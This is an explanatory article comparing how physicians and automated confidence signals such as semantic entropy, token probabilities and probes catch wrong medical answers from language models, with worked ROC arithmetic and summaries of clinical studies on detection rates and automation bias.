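# Domain experts and automated confidence signals in spotting wrong model answers

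## What is being compared, and how can an expert and a signal be scored alike?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical, legal and technical questions in fluent prose, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. Two kinds of check can catch a wrong answer before anyone acts on it. A person trained in the field can read it. Or software can compute a confidence signal, a number that should be lower when the answer is wrong, from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, from the variation among its answers, or from the activity inside its network. (Some signals, such as entropy, rise with doubt instead. Only the sign changes.)

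The lung cancer drug sotorasib acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked what the drug acts on, sometimes gave this answer and sometimes named G12D, a different mutant, under identical instructions. An oncologist who knows the drug can reject "G12D" on sight, but a physician from another specialty may well miss the error because the two names differ by one letter. An automated signal uses no knowledge of oncology. Software asks the model the question ten times and marks the answer as doubtful because the responses disagree.

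The oncologist judges the answer on the screen, whereas the disagreement among ten answers is a property of the question and would be just as large if the reader had received the correct "G12C". *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such signals, separates scores for a question from scores for a question and answer together. A score for the question alone will raise false alarms when the model was undecided but answered correctly.

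### How a signal gets its number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

Long answers get a low total simply for being long, so researchers usually divide by the number of tokens, N. Perplexity is the same average on another scale:

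perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x) )

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean more doubt. Farquhar and colleagues concede that dividing by length has some practical success but little theory behind it. Dividing by length also dilutes the effect of the token that decides the answer. Suppose an answer about sotorasib has 20 tokens, and the model gave 19 of them a probability of 0.98 but the decisive letter only 0.55. The perplexity is 1.05, compared with 1.02 if the letter had also had a probability of 0.98.

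Multiple-choice exam questions avoid this difficulty. *UQMIA* (2026) tests twenty models on questions about medical imaging. It takes each model's raw scores for the four option letters, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses the chosen letter's share as the confidence. However, professionals rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

Perplexity describes one answer. Entropy describes the spread of all the answers that the model might have given:

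H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x), summed over every possible answer y

Entropy is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers share it. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers usually estimate entropy by sampling several answers, averaging their length-adjusted log-probabilities, and reversing the sign.

Entropy over strings of words has an obvious defect. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers, so a model that is certain of the fact and relaxed about the phrasing looks uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues compute the entropy over meanings instead, in three steps:

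1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, with the randomness of the model's word choice left on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescale them so that the groups sum to 1, and compute SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x) over the groups.

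If the model's owner does not release token probabilities, a discrete version replaces P(c | x) with the share of sampled answers in group c. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30. Ten answers that agree give 0, even if all ten are G12D and therefore wrong, an error discussed in a later section.

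Each step can go wrong. In one case, a model was asked when a television service was launched, and it gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The grouping step counted these as different meanings, so a correct answer was scored as uncertain. Ten samples can also be too few. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the discrete version at ordinary sample sizes with a reference value from 100 samples. They found that it is too low on average, because small samples miss some of the meanings the model could have produced. The same name is also sometimes used for a different formula. Kang and colleagues print an estimator that takes an unweighted average of −ln P(c | x) over the groups. With sample shares as the probabilities, it rates a nine-to-one split as more uncertain (1.20) than a six-to-four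 split (0.71), whereas the weighted formula above gives 0.33 and 0.67.

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and the answer it had just proposed, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability it gave to option A, which they call P(True). On short-answer tasks, P(True) separated right from wrong answers better when the model first saw five of its own sampled answers. Longer tasks such as programming gained less from this. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. A cruder method is to ask the model to write down its confidence as a percentage.

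A probe goes inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts from this list whether the answer is correct. It has to learn from questions whose answers someone has already marked. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran trivia questions through open models, stored the activations h at the last token of each question, and sorted them by whether the model went on to answer correctly. They averaged each group. The difference between the two averages, w = μ(correct) − μ(wrong), is a direction, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the averages:

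score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

They repeated this at regularly spaced layers and kept the layer that separated the groups best, usually one in the second half of the network. Other teams fit the weights with logistic regression, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), where the probe computes w · h + b and converts the result into a probability. The position in the text where activations are taken also matters. *LUMOS* (2026) uses those at the end of the answer, so its probe can in principle tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question, which a probe on the question alone cannot do.

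Probes take little compute to run once trained, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 marked questions. But the direction they learned on trivia performed close to chance on school mathematics problems, so a probe for tax law, for example, would probably need marked tax questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes also work less well on a model set to reason at length before answering, though a small neural network recovers some of the lost performance.

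What a hospital or a law firm can use depends on what it can get out of the model.

| Signal | Raw material | Access required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence probability, perplexity | One answer | Token probabilities |
| Entropy | Several answers | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | Token probabilities, or text alone in the discrete version |
| P(True) | One answer and a follow-up question | Probability of a single token |
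| Written percentage | The model's reply to a follow-up question | Text alone |
| Probe | Activations, plus marked answers for training | The model's internals |

McCabe and colleagues point out that commercial providers do not always release token probabilities or activations. A probe cannot be used without activations. Kang and colleagues list P(True) among the methods that need only text, although the original version needs the probability of one token. A user without that probability could ask the follow-up question many times and count the replies.

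A second model that grades the answer differs from all of these because its grade depends on its own knowledge, not on the first model's uncertainty. In *CLExEval* (2026), even the strictest such grader passed nearly half of the clinical answers that experts had agreed were failures.

### A point and a curve

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The base rate, the share of answers that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 10%. An expert reads all 1,000 and accepts or rejects each one. The expert rejects 40 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The expert's sensitivity, the share of wrong answers caught, is 40%, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers rejected, is 5%.

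A signal produces 1,000 numbers, so someone has to pick a threshold for turning them into verdicts and reject every answer on the doubtful side of it. A looser threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that the signal rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

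The expert's judgments therefore give a single point on the ROC plot, while the signal gives a curve. Comparing the expert's accuracy with the signal's AUROC is misleading, because at low base rates accuracy mostly rewards accepting answers. The expert above judged 40 wrong and 855 correct answers properly, an accuracy of 89.5%, which looks better than an AUROC of 0.80. A reader who accepted every answer would reach 90% without catching any of the wrong ones.

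A fairer method is to see whether the person's point lies above or below the machine's curve, which *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) describes as a popular way to compare doctors with diagnostic software. In practice this means setting the signal's threshold so that it, too, rejects 5% of the correct answers, and then counting the errors it catches. Where a paper prints the area and no curve, the reader has to assume a shape. The usual assumption is that the doubt scores of correct and of wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width, with their centres d′ standard deviations apart. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, set out the two formulas that follow from it:

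AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

sensitivity = Φ( Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + d′ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a proportion, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.80, close to the average that Farquhar and colleagues report for semantic entropy, corresponds to a d′ of 1.19. The sensitivity is then Φ(−1.64 + 1.19), or about 32%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and Φ(−0.84 + 1.19), or about 64%, at a false-alarm rate of 20%.

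| Who or what checks | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 900) | Judged properly (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| Signal, strict threshold | 32 | 45 | 887 |
| Signal, loose threshold | 64 | 180 | 784 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 900 |

At equal false alarms, the expert catches eight more errors than the signal. With the loose threshold, the signal catches 24 more errors than the expert, but it also sends 180 correct answers back for a second look. Whether the loose threshold is worth using depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much effort a needless check takes, which AUROC doesn't measure.

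The eight-error difference is uncertain because, with only 100 wrong answers to find, an expert who catches 40 may have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 31% to 50%. The comparison depends even more on the assumption that the scores of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out. If the scores of wrong answers are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of correct ones, a signal with the same AUROC of 0.80 catches 47 errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If they are spread only two-thirds as widely, it catches 17. A signal with this AUROC could therefore catch more errors than the expert or fewer than half as many. Readers don't need to make this assumption when a study reports sensitivity at a stated false-alarm rate.

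The formulas can also turn the expert's single point into an area. A hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5% imply a d′ of 1.39 and an AUROC of about 0.84. But many curves pass through a single point, and this estimate depends on the same assumption about widths. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated memory experiments in which two groups had the same ability and differed only in their readiness to say yes. Percent correct and single-point d′ often showed a false difference in ability. Experts who check model answers surely also differ in their readiness to say "wrong", so a cautious reviewer can look more skilled than an equally able colleague.

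Experts can produce their own curve if they grade their suspicion on a scale. Radiologists have done so for mammograms, and *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) computes an area of 0.934 from such scores. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object to imposing scales on tasks where clinicians normally answer yes or no, because the test then no longer resembles the work. They prefer to fit one summary curve through the points of many readers, and they warn against the common practice of averaging those points. For example, if two equally skilled reviewers have sensitivities of 40% at 5% false alarms and 71% at 20%, their average is 55% at 12.5%, but the curve they share passes through 60% at that false-alarm rate. Averaging therefore makes the reviewers look less skilled than they are, while the machine's curve is unaffected. When Oakden-Rayner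 and Palmer redrew a well-known comparison of 22 dermatologists with an image classifier, reading the points off the published figure, the dermatologists' summary curve had an area of 0.97 against the classifier's 0.94. In the original comparison, the dermatologists' average point had fallen below the classifier's curve. That study used photographs of skin, but the same arithmetic applies to text.

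Calibration is a separate property. A signal is calibrated if, among answers it rates at 80%, about 80% are correct. To measure this, Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions by confidence into ten equally large groups, compare each group's average confidence with the share that was correct, and average the gaps. A signal that gave 99% to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but its percentages would badly mislead readers. A signal that gave 90% to every answer in the example above would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. AUROC matters when deciding which answers to send to a reviewer, and calibration matters once the reviewer sees the number itself. Calibration is also easier to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a single rescaling of its probabilities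 largely fixed this.

### Which errors, which experts, and whose labels

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate do not depend arithmetically on the base rate, so they are easier to compare across studies than accuracy is. The share of rejections that are right does depend heavily on the base rate. In the example, where one answer in ten is wrong, 40 of the expert's 85 rejections are right, a little under half. Errors in actual use can be much rarer. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate model-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences contained a hallucination, meaning a clinically relevant inaccuracy with no basis in the source. At that rate, the same expert would catch about 6 of the 15 wrong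 sentences in every thousand and reject 49 correct ones, so roughly one rejection in nine would be right. The base rate in test sets is often quite different. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, 131 of the 260 prompts belong to the hallucination half, and nearly nine in ten of the same expert's rejections would be right.

The base rate can vary even within a single task. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model reviewed 213 prescriptions and made things up in 19.7% of them. That rate fell to 4.7% on the same prescriptions when the model had access to drug package inserts.

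All the errors in the notes and prescriptions were natural: a model made them unprompted, and people found them afterwards. Seeded errors are mistakes that researchers put into an answer to see whether readers notice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of this kind, in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, and one randomised group received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in it. Seeding has real advantages. The researchers know exactly where every mistake is, and they need not wait through a thousand sentences for fifteen of them. The price is that someone chose the mistakes, and their size, kind and number may not match what models produce. (The main outcome in that trial was also a diagnostic reasoning score, from which one cannot read how many errors the physicians spotted.)

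Seeded errors are unrepresentative, and they create a more serious problem for signals. The model didn't write them, so there is no uncertainty from the time of writing to measure. Semantic entropy for the question stays the same whatever the researchers insert. Researchers can feed the altered text back through the model and read off token probabilities or P(True), but Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge than answers from elsewhere, because its own tend to lie close to the edge of what it considers right. A signal tested on planted mistakes may therefore look better than it would on the model's own. This is probably one reason why so few studies test experts and signals on the same answers. When the expert's point and the signal's curve come from different sets of questions, a gap between them may only mean that one set was harder.

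"Expert" here means a person trained in the field of the question, which covers a wide range of experience. One study that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer re-analysed had 301 readers of skin images, 48 with less than a year of experience and 15 with more than ten years. The 44 physicians in the GPT-4o trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which most of their colleagues have not. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment on skin diagnosis with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, in which those with more clinical training were less swayed by fluent AI explanations. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the readers' specialty and seniority.

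Scoring either one also depends on who decides that an answer is wrong. The choice of grader matters little for simple factual questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grading model and a human annotator agreed on at least 98% of answers. Professional questions are harder to grade. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports that agreement between people who label factual accuracy is usually 0.6 to 0.8, on scales where 1 is perfect. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared six medical experts with a grading model on open-ended exam questions and found a chance-corrected agreement of 0.649, after dropping some questions as poor or outdated. An expert being tested is therefore often graded by other experts, or by a model standing in for them, so an apparent miss may be a difference of opinion.

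Grading mistakes can greatly distort both scores. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), a study of questions about electrocardiography, a human expert checked a sample of answers and accepted all of those the grading model had marked correct, but also nearly half of those it had marked incorrect. With labels like these, a signal that perfectly separated right from wrong answers would score an AUROC of only about 0.75, and a flawless expert would appear to miss half of all errors, because half of the answers labelled as errors would actually be correct.

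Some researchers write questions that determine in advance which answers are wrong. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) wrote 45 of their 100 orthodontic items about things that do not exist, so any substantive elaboration is wrong and no one has to adjudicate it. This makes the labels about as reliable as they can be, but orthodontists seldom ask about nonexistent appliances in practice.

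## How often do physicians catch wrong model answers unaided?

Physicians who review a model's answers without a flag or confidence score usually miss more than half of the errors, though catch rates range from about one in six to four in five. Much of the variation comes from the kind of error and from what the researchers counted as a catch. A physician might have to mark an answer as wrong, correct a draft before sending it, or only decline to act on a claim. Several of the tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how physicians review answers than of what mistakes current models make.

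Few tests exist. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, drew on 21 sources, of which only five were empirical studies or model evaluations. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and expert opinion.

### Verdicts on finished answers

The fullest figures come from general-practice trainees in China. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o answer 386 questions from a mock exam for attending physicians and explain each answer. Two senior general practitioners with more than ten years of clinical teaching judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They found 74 wrong answers and 13 correct answers with faulty explanations. The researchers then showed 137 trainees a set of answers, half of which contained one of these errors, and the trainees marked each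 answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The trainees were 26 years old on average. Just over half had passed the physicians' qualifying exam, and about a third had never used AI. They worked in group sessions so that nobody could look anything up.

Zhou and colleagues count accepting a correct answer as a "hit". Reversing their figures to measure error detection gives a median sensitivity of 26% and a median false-alarm rate of 14%. These rates allow only two verdicts, so the researchers must have either dropped the "uncertain" replies or counted them as one of the other two. The trainees' average d′ was 0.39, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61 if their doubts about right and wrong answers are equally spread out. Zhou and colleagues did not test a confidence signal on these answers, so only a rough comparison across separate studies is possible. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC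 of 0.80 on other questions, and a signal with that AUROC would catch about 54% of errors at the trainees' false-alarm rate, but semantic entropy may not reach 0.80 on this exam.

Half of the answers in the test were wrong, whereas GPT-4o's actual error rate on the exam was about one in five. If the trainees' rates carried over to an ordinary batch of 100 answers, they would catch 5 of the 20 wrong ones and reject 11 of the 80 correct ones. They would judge 74 answers correctly, compared with 80 for someone who accepted everything. Their review would therefore be worthwhile only if a missed error were more than about twice as harmful as a needless check.

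The trainees judged least accurately on the clinical cases, where GPT-4o got only 44.2% of questions right, though they applied stricter standards to these cases than to the rest. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they require. From simple recall up to clinical evaluation, the trainees' accuracy fell while their d′ rose, which looks contradictory. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two formulas, but the two measures would normally move together if there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers. I think the mix of right and wrong answers is a likelier cause.

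GPT-4o got about 70% of the evaluation questions wrong, so most of the answers in that group were probably wrong too. A reader who accepts nearly every answer scores badly on such a group, even with slightly better judgment.

In a smaller test, described in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026), 20 emergency medicine and trauma surgery physicians from four German hospitals each read four medical paper abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations. The physicians declined to act on the false abstracts in 17 of 40 readings (43%), but also on the accurate ones in 9 of 40 (23%).

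These physicians caught 43% of the false abstracts, compared with 26% for the trainees, but mostly because they were more willing to reject any abstract, true or false. Their d′ is about 0.57, which under the normal-curve formulas means they would catch about 30% of the false abstracts at the trainees' false-alarm rate of 14%. The sample is also small enough that guessing could explain the result. The diagnostic odds ratio was 2.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 6.73, which includes the value of 1 expected from a worthless test.

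Declining to act is an imprecise measure of detection, because a careful doctor may not want to change a treatment based on one abstract, even a sound one. The ratings of the abstracts are better evidence. The physicians gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88) and almost identical scores for structure. They gave the abstracts they would act on higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure than the ones they would not. They seem to have relied on their impression of quality, which had little to do with whether the claims were true.

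*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a newsletter article, reports the lowest catch rate, which comes from a September 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient. The 15.8% is hard to interpret because Ashoo doesn't report how often the clinicians rejected correct answers. A false-alarm rate of 2% would mean they were cautious but fairly discerning, while a rate of 16% would mean they were guessing.

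### Corrections to a draft

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, edited the drafts as needed and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

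On average, the 20 physicians corrected about a third of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians (65%) missed each faulty draft. Since the average miss rate was barely higher, the four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, so one unusually obscure mistake can't explain the low catch rate. In a survey, 90% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

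Edits are an imperfect record of what a physician noticed. A physician who sees a mistake but thinks it too small to fix is counted as having missed it, and one who deletes the faulty sentence only for brevity is counted as having caught it. PcMED Project reports no false-alarm rate, and it is unclear how one would be defined, since physicians change correct sentences for many reasons.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 153 children treated in a paediatric emergency department to a discharge document either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with model-written drafts. The errors in these drafts occurred naturally. Clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly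 expanded abbreviations (27%). With so few errors, both rates are uncertain, roughly 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations, but the ranges do not overlap.

An unsupported addition may well clash with what the clinician remembers, since they have probably just examined the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and all three are correctly spelled medical terms that fit into a grammatical sentence. The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not simply signing whatever they received, but Yesil points out that we can't infer anything about the remaining errors from a count of edits.

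Omissions may be even harder to catch. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. GPT-4 left out clinically relevant information in 47% of its summaries and made something up in 42%. Only a third were free of errors. The omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and the physical examination. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, explains that to find an omission, the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A test that plants only false statements doesn't measure whether readers catch omissions, so it probably overestimates how well they catch errors overall.

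### Damage to a diagnosis

The 44 physicians in the GPT-4o trial mentioned earlier, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, were asked to diagnose patients, not to judge or correct the model's output. Researchers led from Lahore recruited them at several medical institutions in Pakistan and gave them 75 minutes for six written cases. All of them could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference works. For 22 of the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained planted errors. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the public record of the trial, describes these errors as subtle but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Doctors with only provisional registration were eligible, so some participants may have been at the very start of their careers.

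The trial's main outcome was a composite score, defined in its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025). Physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose a top diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The top diagnosis and each next step were worth up to two points each, so a physician who followed the model to a wrong diagnosis could still earn points for sensible tests.

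*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the trial, gives average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the partly flawed advice. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The share of cases with the right top diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. (Ashoo quotes the second pair of figures, rounded, as the trial's accuracy.)

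Those averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other physicians on the three clean cases, its accuracy on the flawed ones was about 62%. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the physicians who did consult it got about half of the flawed cases right, or closer to 40% using the adjusted difference. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the planted errors lowered accuracy far more than the overall averages indicate.

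Even so, half is not a catch rate, because the registration lists no outcome for noticing an error. A physician who distrusted the advice but had no better idea would score as badly as one who believed it, and a physician who settled on the right diagnosis before opening the recommendation could score well without noticing the mistake. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students that did include such a group. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations.

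### What moves the catch rate

| Readers | Task | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior clinicians | Spot hallucinations in simulated encounters | 15.8% | Not given |
| 137 general-practice trainees | Mark exam answers as right or wrong | 26% | 14% |
| 20 primary care physicians | Edit replies to patients | About 33% | Not given |
| 20 emergency and trauma physicians | Decide whether to act on an abstract | 43% | 23% |
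| Paediatric emergency clinicians | Edit discharge documents for their own patients | 82% of unsupported additions, 27% of wrong abbreviations | Not given |

Catch rates appear to rise with seniority, but the task also changes from row to row, and the gap between the trainees and the German physicians mostly disappears once their false-alarm rates are equal. In the Chinese study, trainees' strictness did not differ significantly by the year they began training. Those who had not yet passed the qualifying exam were, if anything, stricter. They made up 12 of the 18 neutral or strict judges and 52 of the 119 lenient ones. That difference could easily be chance, and stricter trainees are not necessarily more skilled.

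Knowledge of the specific subject may matter more than years in the profession. Zhou and colleagues cite a pilot study by Micocci and colleagues (2021) in which most general practitioners failed to reject a wrong AI diagnosis of a skin lesion, but those who knew some dermatology did better. The Columbia experiment on skin diagnosis fits either explanation, because the participants with more clinical training probably also knew more about skin disease.

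The Lahore trial shows that physicians trained in AI literacy remain vulnerable to automation bias, but not whether the training changed how vulnerable they were. Ashoo concludes that it made no difference, yet every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The course may have reduced the bias, or increased it by making physicians more comfortable with the tool. The trial also cannot show whether access to reference works made a difference, because every participant was free to use them.

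How experience with AI relates to strictness is also unclear. Zhou and colleagues report that trainees who had used AI judged its answers more strictly, with an odds ratio of 10.43. In the raw counts, however, AI users were more lenient, as 11 of the 18 neutral or strict judges had never used AI, compared with 38 of the 119 lenient ones. Adjusting for other factors can reverse a relationship like this, but the smaller group had only 18 people and the confidence interval ran from 1.57 to 62.05, so it would be unwise to base a training programme on the result.

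More time ought to help, though neither Zhou and colleagues nor the Lahore researchers varied it, and the trainees who judged more strictly finished a little sooner. The time needed for a proper check depends on what the physician is checking. Ashoo divides the work into confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, deciding whether the model interpreted them properly, and deciding whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step can be as simple as following a link. The last may require the physician to read the studies and reach a conclusion independently, which is the work the model was supposed to save. *For the record* mentions simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, which is enough time to compare the note with a fresh memory of the consultation but hardly enough to review the literature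 on a treatment.

Having something to check the text against probably makes the largest difference to how many errors physicians catch. The trainees, who had only their own medical knowledge, caught a quarter of the errors, while the paediatric clinicians, who had the chart and the child, removed four-fifths of the unsupported additions. *For the record* reports an even larger effect for notes produced by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, misheard words often leave a sentence that makes no sense, which makes them a different problem from a chatbot's false claims. As the abbreviations show, a chart helps only if something prompts the clinician to look at it. Likewise, physicians in the Lahore trial had no reason to open the reference works if they found the advice convincing.

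Telling readers to expect errors does not seem to be enough by itself. The Chinese trainees had to judge every answer, so they knew that any of them could be wrong, yet they accepted about three-quarters of the wrong ones. The primary care physicians, who were replying to patients, corrected a slightly larger share of errors than the trainees caught. The two groups differed in seniority and in the errors they faced, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a warning, but it is evidence against the idea that physicians miss errors mainly because nobody asked them to look.

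### Would physicians be more careful with real patients?

Physicians might be more vigilant on a ward than when answering a questionnaire, because on a ward they know the patient and a missed error can cause harm for which they are responsible. Yesil raises this point about the German abstracts, since what doctors say they would do on paper may differ from what they do in an emergency room. The junior clinicians in Ashoo's account did not become more vigilant as the stakes rose, but the stakes were simulated, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave with a real patient.

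Simulations can also overstate how often physicians catch errors. Half of the answers in the Chinese study contained errors, as did half of the German abstracts and four of the 18 patient messages. A clinician who reviews notes in which one or two sentences in a hundred are wrong has much less reason to stay alert. The Lahore researchers list other pressures that their trial lacked, including crowded clinics, fatigue after long shifts and financial incentives to work fast. Each would probably lower the catch rate in practice.

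The discharge trial is the best test of the objection, because the patients were real and the clinicians signed the documents. The clinicians caught 24 of 44 errors (55%) across both kinds, a higher rate than in any of the simulations, which gives the objection some support. But that rate depends heavily on the mix of errors, and for abbreviations the clinicians did no better than physicians in simulations. The result also comes from one department, where the clinicians could check the drafts against what they knew of the child, which a physician asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug cannot do.

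The errors that remained may also have been minor. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. The errors in the San Francisco summaries were mostly mild too, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more. Busy clinicians may let small mistakes stand and save their attention for dangerous ones, in which case the 27% for abbreviations would understate how well they catch those. The discharge trial cannot show whether they do, because it recorded how clinicians handled two kinds of error but did not separate errors by severity.

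## How well do automated signals pick out wrong medical answers?

Automated signals separate right from wrong answers well on medical licensing exams, where a model picks one option from a short list. Token probability has reached an AUROC of 0.87 on these exams, and semantic entropy about 0.90. Both figures come from favourable conditions, and the signals do much worse on specialist-level questions, exams from an unfamiliar source and free text. Where physicians took part in these studies, they labelled answers right or wrong, but nobody measured how many errors they would have caught themselves, so comparing the signals with physicians requires combining separate studies.

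### Licensing exams

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Three were OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), and six were open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. Each model had to reply with only the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then looked up the probability the model had given that letter. They left out the Claude and Gemini models because these did not offer token probabilities at the time.

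| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Wrong answers flagged by token probability | Correct answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 83% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 63% | 34% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 88% | 56% |

The last two columns use the threshold that gave each model the largest gap between the two rates. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so in 1,000 of its answers the signal would flag about 96 of the 110 wrong ones and 187 of the 890 correct ones. Only about a third of the flagged answers would be wrong, but the roughly 720 unflagged answers would include only about 14 wrong ones.

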